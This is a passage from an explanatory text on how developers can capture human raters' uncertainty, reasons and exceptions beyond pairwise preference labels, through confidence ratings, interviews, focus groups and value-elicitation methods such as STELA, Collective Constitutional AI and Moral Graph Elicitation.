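A single "unsure" button still records several states of mind as the same answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested more specific options on language models. The models could answer that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, or that the two were too similar, rather than having a coin flip as the only alternative. Developers could give human raters similar choices, such as "either would do", "I can't weigh these" and "I have no opinion".

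Raters could also state how confident they are, since a scale from "slightly" to "much" better doesn't separate confidence from how much better they think an answer is. The painkiller rater thought A was much better but had a doubt about the dose, while another rater might be certain that A is only slightly better.

A developer could train on confidence by using soft labels, as with graded preferences. If a rater is 70% sure of A, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. But this treats a strong preference held with doubt like a weak one held with confidence, so it is better to record strength separately. Stated confidence also needs checking against repeated comparisons. If it is accurate, raters will repeat the choices they called 90% certain more often than those they called 60% certain.

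Repeated comparisons don't depend on raters knowing how sure they are. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five raters who each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements and $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater then has 100 repeats, well above their suggested minimum of 15–20. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 14 matching choices, about 6% of people who pick at random would pass, and about 9% of people who repeat their choices 80% of the time would fail.

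Having raters repeat a task can miss a bias that persists between sessions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes, without new data, that stressful working conditions could change what raters prefer. Suppose half of all labels come from strained raters, who choose the more comforting answer 70% of the time, and half from rested raters, who choose it 50% of the time. The labels will show a 60% preference for the comforting answer, however many the developer collects. If the strained raters repeat the task under the same strain, they may give the same answers each time.

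| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The rater sees no clear winner | Doesn't say why |
| "Unsure" option | The rater can't or won't judge | Raters may use it to avoid effort |
| Confidence rating | How doubtful the rater feels about each choice | People may misjudge their own certainty |
| Repeated comparison | Whether the choice is stable | Can't tell a change of mind from noise without more repeats or a reason |
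| Reading behaviour | Possible hesitation, without asking | Weak link to agreement, and no direct measure of doubt |

It would probably be most useful to offer specific "unsure" options and repeat a small set of comparisons. Tracking how raters read requires an unusual interface and so far identifies doubt poorly. To test the options, developers could slightly improve one answer and ask raters to compare the pair again. Raters who chose "either would do" should usually now prefer the improved answer, while those who chose "I can't weigh these" should often remain undecided. If both groups responded alike, the options would not be distinguishing indifference from conflict.

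## What interviews and moderated discussions recover

Strength ratings, written reasons and "unsure" buttons record answers to questions the developer chose in advance. In an interview, the next question can depend on the last answer. If the rater in the painkiller example says that some people shouldn't get the dose, the interviewer can ask which people.

Researchers usually use semi-structured interviews to recover what preference labels leave out. The interviewer follows a prepared topic guide but adapts the questions to what the participant says (*SparkMe*, 2026). These studies tend to be small because expert interviewers have limited time, so some researchers now have language models ask the questions instead.

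### Studying everyone a technology affects

The use of such interviews to study technology owes much to value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s. Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as what a person or group considers important in life. Designers using the approach identify the people a technology affects and the values at stake for them (conceptual work), study those people through interviews and other methods (empirical work), and examine how a design supports or hinders their values (technical work). They move back and forth between these tasks as a project develops.

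The approach covers both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by other people's use. Patients, for example, are indirect stakeholders in a medical records system that doctors and insurers use.

In one project, researchers filmed a public plaza and showed the live view on a large screen in an office. They tested whether the view benefited the person working there, and also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether one person or millions would see their image. Men who had walked through the plaza were more worried than men who had watched the screen.

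For the painkiller question, the direct stakeholders include people in pain and carers who ask for someone else. Indirect stakeholders include a child whose parent asks about a dose and a nurse who treats overdoses. Paid raters may belong to none of these groups.

### From a topic guide to a transcript

Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, recommend asking whether something is "all right or not all right", and then asking why. They illustrate the value of a second "why" with an older person who objects to video monitoring at home. The person doesn't mind the family knowing that visitors come, but doesn't want them to know who they are. Asked why again, the person explains that they might have a new friend, which is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a conflict between reassuring the family and controlling information, and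 the second shows that privacy is the underlying concern.

Concrete scenarios help because people often can't describe their values when asked. Someone who struggles to define "safety" may know at once what an assistant should do for a worried parent. The interviewer can then change one detail at a time to find where the rater's judgement changes. In a study of public records, researchers asked how comfortable people were with searches by state, city, neighbourhood and home address. An interviewer could ask about the painkiller dose for an adult, a 15-year-old and a nine-year-old.

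Researchers can prepare these questions from a list of stakeholders. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), researchers analyzed the direct and indirect stakeholders of AI design tools to find value conflicts to raise in interviews. Pilot interviews also help. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models, researchers ran 11 pilots to settle the themes of the interview guide and excluded the pilots from the results.

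Answers are harder to compare because the format is flexible. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) notes that its interview participants didn't all get exactly the same questions in the same order. If one person mentions children and another doesn't, the second may not have been asked a question that brought children to mind.

After the interview, researchers transcribe the recording and sort passages into categories, a process called qualitative coding. A value sensitive design project may use a coding manual that gives each category a name, a definition and up to three sample answers. The manual for the plaza study was 36 pages long.

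### An interview with the painkiller rater

In this invented exchange, the rater has just chosen the dose in answer A over the referral in answer B.

| Interviewer's question | Rater's answer | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose A? | "The figure is on the packet anyway." | Reason |
| Why does that matter? | "Declining doesn't keep it from anybody. It only fails the person who's thrown the packet away and can't find a pharmacy open." | The concern behind the reason |
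| How bad would it be if the assistant gave answer B? | "Bad. They'd be left with nothing. I'd take A even if it were rude and full of typos." | Strength |
| Is there anyone who shouldn't get answer A? | "Someone who sounded suicidal. I'd pick B for them. Really, I'd want it to ask if they were all right." | Exception |
| Is there anything in A that you couldn't vouch for? | "Whether the maximum is right for a frail 80-year-old." | Doubt |

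The second question makes the rater's reason easier to test. If the rater cares whether people could easily find the information elsewhere, they might feel differently about a drug whose maximum dose isn't on the packet, and the interviewer can ask about such a drug straight away.

When asked about strength, the rater ranked the gap between A and B above two other flaws instead of giving a number. Developers need comparisons like this when an update improves some answers and makes others worse. The rater's doubt concerns a medical fact, so the developer can check it with a pharmacist instead of treating the rater's choice as random.

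In the answer about exceptions, the rater described a response that neither option offered. A second pairwise comparison in which the user sounded suicidal would have recorded only a preference for B. A model trained on that label would learn to refer such users to a pharmacist, although the rater wanted it to ask how they were.

### Interviews about refusals

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used one-to-one interviews to study how chatbots should refuse requests from people seeking mental health support. They first surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for such support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals over Zoom for 40–60 minutes each.

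The interviewers asked users to describe a refusal they had experienced, how they felt, and what they wished had happened instead. Professionals saw six scenarios collected through the survey and picked two or three to discuss. For each, the interviewers asked whether the chatbot had responded appropriately, what had gone right or wrong, and what a better response would have been.

The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, developing themes through repeated reading and discussion. One researcher coded all the transcripts, two others helped analyse selected passages, and the team met weekly. They organised the results into five phases of a refusal: the expectations people bring, the moment that triggers it, its wording, the referral to other help, and what happens afterwards. A comparison between two refusals could cover the wording and the referral, but it would miss several participants'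 request that the chatbot explain its limits before anyone confided in it.

One user, U1, distinguished "hard" refusals, which plainly decline, from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she preferred them because "they're easy to identify". She thought soft refusals could feel gentler to newcomers. She proposed a "listening mode", in which people could keep talking while the chatbot stopped responding in its usual voice. A pairwise label comparing the two kinds of refusal would have recorded only her preference for the hard one, not her shame, her view about newcomers or her proposed alternative.

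Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had done "the right thing". He mentioned that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Others found referrals useless or frightening, partly because a call to a crisis line can bring the police. These accounts link people's opinions of the same advice to their circumstances, and a developer could ask users about those circumstances.

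The professionals supplied conditions from clinical practice. One said her concern about suicide rises if someone has a plan, again if they have the means, and again if they have tried before. The painkiller rater's exception for a user who "sounded suicidal" was far less detailed. Another professional discussed a chatbot that had refused to tell someone where to find methamphetamine. She understood the refusal, but said a clinician would ask what the person was seeking. They might, for example, want the drug because a landlord had offered to waive the rent in exchange for it.

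The survey also asked people to rate the psychological effect of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the middle. But U2, the man who later came to agree with the advice, said the refusal had felt like "losing a friend". Someone who saw only the averages would miss this and might conclude that refusals hardly matter.

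The study is less informative about how common such feelings are. Only 13 of the 32 surveyed users said a chatbot had refused them while they were seeking support. The survey's original scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Tang and colleagues also showed interviewees six ready-made design recommendations, which may have prompted some of the requests reported in the study.

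### Interviewing people who have also chosen between answers

Tang and colleagues didn't collect pairwise labels, so their findings don't establish that interviews explain them. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* Seven medical professionals and students compared pairs of answers to 212 health queries, then gave interviews scheduled for 30 minutes. One answer in each pair came from an ordinary language model and the other from the same model with access to medical textbooks and guidelines.

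The evaluators preferred the ordinary model's answer in 176 of the 212 pairs. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, they preferred the ordinary version by 136 to 4, which is surprising because it lacked the extra medical material. The interviews could have explained this result, but the reported questions were about the benefits and harms of language models in general and the kinds of query they handle best.

The answers still contain reasons that a label would omit. One evaluator wanted models to avoid definitive language because a laboratory error or a patient's choice of words could change the assessment. Another liked a response that began by admitting it wasn't from a doctor. But we can't tell whether either concern decided any comparison. To find out, an interviewer would have had to show the evaluators particular pairs again and ask about them, preferably including some of the four in which Gemini's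 textbook version won.

### STELA's focus groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used moderated group discussions to find out how people from four historically marginalised communities in the United States wanted chatbots to behave. In focus groups, unlike interviews, participants respond to one another as well as to the moderator, so they may hear considerations they had missed, but each has less time to explain their own view.

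The researchers, from Google DeepMind, held eight 90-minute groups between December 2022 and March 2023, two for each community. The 44 participants comprised 12 women, 9 Latino, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian people, grouped by the identity for which the researchers had recruited them. The process had four stages:

1. **Preparing the dialogues.** Experts listed themes in abusive speech towards each community. The researchers used one chatbot to provoke another into producing dialogues on these themes, then picked 6–10 for each session. They chose ambiguous cases and left out strongly toxic ones.
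2. **Eliciting views.** Before the session, participants rated how appropriate each dialogue was on a seven-point scale and could write down their reasons. They then discussed it with a moderator and rated it again, without seeing one another's ratings.
3. **Writing rules.** Two researchers separately turned participants' objections and suggestions into rules, compared their versions and merged similar ones. This produced 38 rules.
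4. **Checking the rules.** Four outside experts each reviewed the rules for one community to see whether they were clear and faithful to what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues then compared the 38 rules with three published sets: 57 for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, and some rules fell into more than one. The table gives each category's share of the total.

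| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Considerate | 13% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 31% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Formal | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Deferential | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

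"Humble" means admitting uncertainty and not making unfounded assumptions, and "deferential" means putting humanity's interests ahead of the AI's own. The communities' rules put more weight on impartiality, context and sources, and much less on preventing harm.

Part of the contrast probably comes from the method. The researchers had removed strongly toxic answers, so participants saw few of them and had less reason to suggest rules against harm. The categories also overlap. A STELA rule against prejudice towards racial or religious groups counted as impartial, while developers' rules about equal treatment and freedom from discrimination counted as respecting rights. The number of rules in a category doesn't measure its importance either, since one rule against helping people make weapons could matter more than five about citing sources.

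Bergman and colleagues did not compare the rules with pairwise labels from the same 44 people, so their study can't show how much the discussions revealed beyond what ordinary preference data would have.

### What people said about a scholarship

A transcript can contain details that a rating does not, as one dialogue from the Southeast Asian groups shows. A user asked how much a computer science PhD at Berkeley costs, then mentioned coming from a rural part of Southeast Asia and asked about a scholarship. The chatbot said the user would probably be eligible. When the user added that they had worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot changed its answer and said they were "no longer considered underprivileged".

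A score of 2 out of 7 for the chatbot's answer could mean that it had the rules wrong, that "underprivileged" was insulting or that it should have cited a source. Participants were more specific in the discussion. One would have preferred the chatbot to admit that it couldn't "make a determination from [its] vantage point" and direct the user to someone who could. Another didn't want it to "discourage someone right off the bat", since cost can be a big obstacle to higher education.

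These comments identify a fault, a better response and a possible harm. They also suggest which other answers the participants would dislike. For example, a chatbot that confidently promised the scholarship would be more encouraging but would still be deciding without enough information.

The quoted comments don't show how sure the speakers were, or how this fault compared with those in other dialogues. Participants could also write down their reasons before the session, so some of the information in the comments might have been available without a discussion. Comparing the written reasons with the later comments would show what the discussion added. The two sets of ratings could show whether opinions changed, but Bergman and colleagues base their findings on the comments and the rules.

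### Concerns that neither answer addresses

Suppose a rater had to compare two replies to the software engineer, one saying the user was eligible and one saying they were not. A rater who thought a chatbot shouldn't decide the matter would still have to pick one. The label would count as evidence about eligibility, and no number of further labels on the same pair would reveal the objection, because both replies decide the matter.

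In an open discussion, participants can suggest the missing reply themselves. STELA also let them add themes. In each community's first session, the moderator asked "what's missing from the themes in these samples, based on your experience?" The researchers added the answers to the themes for that community's second session.

Some of the resulting rules were specific to a community. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want chatbots to infer race from skin colour. One African American participant called an answer about the digital divide "partly correct", but said it ignored unequal state services for Black schools. If both answers in a pair had blamed income alone, a rater could not have expressed that objection by choosing between them.

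In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave participants even more control. Their two pilot groups, 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India, helped decide which qualities mattered in a history assistant for high-school students. Participants first practised on examples from an unrelated subject, so that the researchers wouldn't suggest answers. They then held their own conversations with the assistant, labelled the values they saw in its replies and grouped similar labels. Finally, 6 of the students and 12 of the professionals met in their separate groups to agree on a list.

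The MIT students' labels for the same short reply about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "neutral but nuanced" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". The MIT and Indian groups both used the word "bias", but the Indian group emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group emphasised racial and cultural framing. A developer who only counted uses of the word would have missed this difference.

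The students settled on six qualities and the professionals on eleven. One quality the professionals chose was that the assistant should notice and challenge a false premise in a question. If both answers in a pair accept the premise, the rater can only choose the better-written one, even though both are wrong. One participant had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and only later heard about earlier Korean and Chinese printing. They wanted the assistant to cover printing outside the West. A comparison between a short and a long account of Gutenberg would have recorded at most a preference about length.

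Soni and colleagues conclude that the process found priorities missing from standard benchmarks. Some of the qualities, such as accuracy and a suitable level of complexity, are familiar. Newer ones, such as letting teachers change which school of historical thought an answer is based on, support that conclusion better. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these qualities or compare them with preference labels.

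Open discussion also misses things. None of the STELA rules fall in the category that includes privacy and other human rights, and the long-term risks of AI, which Claude's rules mention, didn't come up. Participants may have taken some of these for granted or had no dialogue that brought them to mind. Pairwise comparison can also be useful after a discussion. Once someone suggests that the chatbot should admit it can't judge eligibility, a developer can write that answer and have a thousand people compare it with the others.

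### What small samples can and cannot show

A small study can discover a concern without showing how common it is. Suppose that researchers pick people at random and that everyone who has a particular concern mentions it. The chance of hearing about it at least once is then:

| Share of people who have the concern | 6 people | 16 people | 44 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 81% | 99% |
| 2% | 11% | 28% | 59% |

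Sixteen interviews would probably reveal a concern held by one person in ten, but would usually miss a concern held by one in fifty. It is much harder to estimate how common a concern is. If four of six randomly chosen users raised a concern, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

Real studies fall short of these assumptions. Tang and colleagues chose people for their varied backgrounds, which helps to find different concerns but makes percentages harder to interpret. Members of a focus group also influence one another, so the views of 44 participants aren't independent.

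The small numbers matter if a developer acts on strong objections. In value sensitive design, the value dams and flows method first removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favours those that many like. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have set the threshold for removal at around 7–10%. With 16 interviewees, one objector (6%) falls below that range and two (12.5%) exceed it, so a single person could decide whether an option is removed.

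Larger samples cost more. STELA paid each participant $150, or $6,600 in total, not counting moderators, experts and analysis. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, so the same money would buy at most 6,600 labels.

### Interviewers, groups and the wish to please

An interviewer can suggest the answer they later report. "You wouldn't tell a child the dose, would you?" encourages the rater to agree, while "Is there anyone who shouldn't get answer A?" lets the rater name any exceptions. Scenarios, definitions and lists of recommendations can also steer people. CALMA aimed to avoid this but still depended on training participants. In the pilot, they first used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", then switched to labels about values after the researchers revised the instructions. The instructions may have helped participants understand the task, but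 they also showed them what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

People may also want to seem agreeable, sensible or kind. A rater who likes blunt answers might tell a concerned interviewer that warnings are essential. Friedman and colleagues suggest describing two opposing views, each with its reason, and asking which is closer to the participant's own. This makes disagreement easier because the interviewer doesn't present either view as the expected one. The interviewers for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* asked how participants' friends and peers used language models, since people may be franker about habits they don't have to admit are their own. However, answers about friends may describe the participants' own habits, what they have seen their friends do, or what they guess their friends do.

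Participants in a group also face pressure from one another. Soni and colleagues warn that discussions can reproduce the inequalities of the wider society, and men were over-represented in both of the discussions they held. The Indian participants disagreed about whether the discussion had helped them reach a consensus. Some blamed a lack of time and others their own inflexibility. STELA and CALMA both collected private ratings before and after a discussion, which help to detect shifts of opinion. However, someone may change a rating because of a good argument or because they don't want to be the only one who disagrees.

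Follow-up questions can't guarantee sincere answers. Wu's participants fluently defended answers they hadn't chosen, and an interviewer who keeps asking "why?" may get an increasingly polished but invented explanation. What people say may also differ from what they do. For example, the painkiller rater might insist that warnings matter but never read them. Friedman and colleagues list this gap among the subjects for empirical work.

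Researchers can misread sincere answers too. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people examined a language model's account of their values, based on their past conversations with a chatbot. They objected to interpretations that went beyond what they had said or missed cultural nuances. Human analysts can make the same mistakes. In STELA, outside experts checked the rules against participants' statements, but the participants were better placed to say whether a rule reflected what they meant.

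### Wanting something and being right to want it

Even a perfectly conducted interview would reveal only what people want. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits's objection that value sensitive design can't distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory as well.

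How serious this is depends on how the answers are used. A wish that the developer finds unethical is still evidence of what a community believes, but if the answers will determine how the model behaves, someone has to decide what to do when they conflict with other people's rights. Bergman and colleagues faced this problem when they had experts review the STELA rules against legal and human rights standards. The experts found some tensions, but the researchers left the review's recommendations out of the published rules so that the rules would reflect the participants' views.

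The designers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, dealt with a similar conflict by building in some values and leaving others open. They built in fairness, accountability and democracy, and let residents and planners judge the forecasts by whatever mattered to them, from walkable streets to room for business. A company could handle the painkiller question the same way, by ruling out answers that help people harm themselves and letting stakeholders decide how readily the assistant should tell other users a dose.

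## What is lost when interviews become rules or training data

A set of interviews can run to hundreds of pages, and the people in them want different things. Before developers can use the answers, someone usually has to sort them, merge similar ones, write rules and turn the rules into a training signal. Each step shortens the material and may remove the same details that a pairwise label omits.

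### Following one answer

In the invented interview, the painkiller rater explained their preference, said how strong it was, and mentioned an exception and a doubt. Suppose a research team processes that interview along with two others. The second participant dislikes doctors who talk down to patients, and the third thinks people have a right to know what is in their medicine.

A researcher first sorts the rater's remarks under codes such as "access to information", "suicide risk" and "unsure of facts". The team then merges the three remarks about access into one statement, "The assistant should give people medical information." They reword this for training as "Choose the response that gives the most medical information." Finally, a language model applies the rule to the two painkiller answers and records that A beat B.

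| Step | Reason | Strength | Exception | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shortened to a topic | Lost, unless it has a code | Kept, but filed apart from the preference | Kept, if someone codes it |
| Merging | Replaced by a broader one | At best replaced by a count of people | Lost, if few people mention it | Usually lost |
| Written rule | Implied at most | Lost, unless rules have weights | Kept, if written into the rule | Kept only as an instruction to check |
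| Training signal | Lost | Lost, if the output is a choice | Kept, if the prompts include such cases | Lost |

Merging loses the most information here. The rater's reason for giving the dose was that it is on the packet, so withholding it keeps it from nobody. That reason doesn't apply to a dose that is hard to find, but the merged rule, which none of the three participants proposed, covers both cases.

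A careful team could keep much more of what participants said by writing a rule such as "State a dose that appears on the packet, but if the user sounds suicidal, ask whether they are all right. Have a pharmacist check the figures for frail patients." Rules this detailed are much harder to write for hundreds of participants who each set different conditions.

### How closely coders agree

What survives the first step depends partly on who does the coding. Researchers often have two people code the same passages separately, then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

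> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two coders each read 100 passages and mark the ones that contain a certain theme:

| | Common theme | Rare theme |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 20 | 2 |
| Only the first marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 60 | 78 |
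| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |

For the common theme, each coder marks 30% of passages, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The coders agree on 80% of passages for both themes, but for the rare theme this is barely better than chance. Exceptions and doubts are often rare in transcripts, so coders may agree on a high percentage of passages even if they can't reliably find them.

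An agreement score of 0.52 counts as moderate on the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, as does the 0.49 that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's coders reached. Even a high kappa shows only that coders use a code consistently. Two coders could agree that the painkiller rater's remark belongs under "access to information", and the code would still leave out the detail about the shut pharmacy.

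Agreement can be lower when coders interpret a whole interview. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, had six experts code 12 two-hour interviews with residents of China about their hopes, anxieties and family problems. The experts picked the most prominent values from a list of 58, which the researchers mapped to ten broad types, such as security. Agreement was 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders.

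A majority vote then reduced each interview to three types. Three types chosen from ten carry at most log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, even if their order is recorded. The result also doesn't show where the experts disagreed, although Kostina and colleagues consider such disagreement productive because it can expose individual biases.

They also had four open-weight language models code the interviews, using several versions of the prompt. Where a model's answers varied most across values was only loosely related to where the experts disagreed, with a correlation of 0.457 at best. Two models varied less than the experts did, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. This is uncertain, because rewording a prompt isn't the same as asking another person, and newer models may do better. Still, a team that let one of these models do all the coding would have little indication of which passages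 were ambiguous.

### Merging hundreds of statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is unusually open about the later steps. The researchers asked 1,002 Americans to write short statements about how an AI should behave and to vote on one another's, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Merging these statements raises the same problem as merging interviews. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

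To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used software that sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes. It found two. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, which protects each group from being outvoted by the other. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 95% support in one group and 75% in the other would score 0.71 and be left out. The cut-off came from the size of Anthropic's existing constitution rather than from anything participants said. That constitution contained 95 ideas, and the researchers kept 95 distinct ideas so that they could compare models trained on the two.

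Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand. One participant had asked for "thoughtful and truthful answers" and another for help "in an honest manner", so the merged statement asked for all three qualities. Merging stopped repeated ideas from getting extra weight, but it also removed a sign of how many people had raised each idea unprompted. STELA's researchers also merged similar rules by hand, while Bell and colleagues have a language model rephrase people's reasons before software groups them.

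Rewording changed the statements again, for example from "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful." Someone who wants respect may be content with either of two polite answers, but the new version requires choosing the more respectful one, however small the difference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording statements could all make the principles less faithful to what the public wanted.

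### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a process meant to keep more of the reason and the context. They think words like "honesty" are too vague to guide a model and slogans hide what people care about. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and considers important in themselves. For example, when you pick a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open and that you can talk intimately there, but only the second check reflects a value.

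Moral Graph Elicitation has four steps:

1. A participant reads a difficult question for ChatGPT and describes what the answer should take into account. GPT-4 asks follow-up questions about choices the participant has made, people they admire, or the good that a rule is meant to protect.
2. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title and a list of things to attend to. If an earlier participant's card seems to mean the same, the participant sees that one instead.
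3. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Participants say whether the person became wiser, with "not sure" as an option.
4. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second for that context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

A value is wiser than an older one if it clarifies what mattered about the older value or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants agreed that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both are meant to lead to a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does this better. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

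The rules for merging cards are stricter than in most qualitative coding. Two cards are merged only if people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things, and if each author would feel that the other's card fully captured their concern. Afterwards, 95% of participants said their merged card represented them well.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The three questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and the process produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows. Participants felt well represented in 89.1% of cases, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair place.

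### How the graph picks a winner

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages. A card gains more from beating a highly ranked card than from beating a low-ranked one. Suppose participants judge card A wiser than each of three other cards, and card D wiser than A. With PageRank's usual settings, D scores 0.38 and A scores 0.34, although A has three direct wins and D has one.

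This can help uncommon expertise rise in the ranking. GPT-4 identified 60 conversations in which participants reported having had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value on one question.

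The same feature gives a single judgement great influence. D's victory depends on one arrow, which participants drew after reading a story GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would reflect good storytelling more than wisdom.

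### What the graph keeps and drops

The graph keeps many of people's reasons in the lists on the cards. It also keeps the context of each judgement, and anyone can trace a winning card back to the conversations behind it. But each arrow resembles a pairwise label, with a context in place of the prompt and two cards in place of the answers. It shows which card is wiser, but not how much wiser it is or how many people were unsure. The researchers left out conflicts between people's values when no third value reconciled them, which happened about 4% of the time. They also ignored the arrows in one small cycle.

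Exceptions can disappear before the graph is built. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 asked about the participant's experience, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own religion would violate the participant's faith. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which seems inconsistent with building a shared graph. The participant objected again, then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 ended the interview there, and the card the participant had seen doesn't contain that condition.

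The card also omits the participant's opposition to abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues see it as a strength that the process turns ideological statements into personal values that others can accept. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what matters to people. But if participants have authority over how the assistant behaves, this person's opinion that it should advise against abortion was part of their contribution.

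### A reward model for one person

Developers can avoid merging people's answers by training a separate reward model for each person. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduced a system for this called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. Each user names a value, such as respect, and judges examples of an AI agent's behaviour.

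The system groups possible examples by similarity and shows one typical case from each group, so a few examples cover a wide range. The person explains each judgement in one to three sentences. A language model then guesses which features mattered to them and suggests others to consider. The person responds and can revise their earlier explanations if their view has changed.

Next, the system looks for examples it can't yet judge. The language model reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability that the person would call a new example respectful. Its uncertainty is

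> U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

U is 0.90 when the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and 0.02 when they are 99% and 1%. The system asks about the example with the highest U and adds the reply to the conversation. The finished reward model is the language model with this conversation in its prompt.

Because nobody summarises the conversation, reasons and exceptions can still affect the judgement. The system uses its uncertainty to choose questions but discards it when setting the final reward, which is 1 if "respectful" is more likely and 0 otherwise. The 55% case and the 99% case therefore receive the same reward.

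### When dialogue helped and when it did not

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples was respectful to its neighbours. In the second, nine people decided whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should swerve or stay on course. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the predictions.

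| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on respect. The networks in the second study received a list of each scenario's features. When they received images instead, the personal networks' accuracy fell to 67%, while the shared network's stayed at 77%.

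Dialogue did best on respect, where people disagreed most about what the value meant. Participants used 12 different features to judge it, and only two of them used the same set. Some had conditional rules, for example that entering a neighbour's orchard was respectful if the neighbour had done it first. Pooling everyone's labels mixed these definitions, and the shared network did no better than chance.

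On the car dilemmas, ordinary labels did better than dialogue. Participants agreed more, and most considered the number of deaths and whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. A network could learn these patterns from 30 labels. A few participants said they decided some hard cases by instinct or "vibes", which are difficult to explain in any dialogue.

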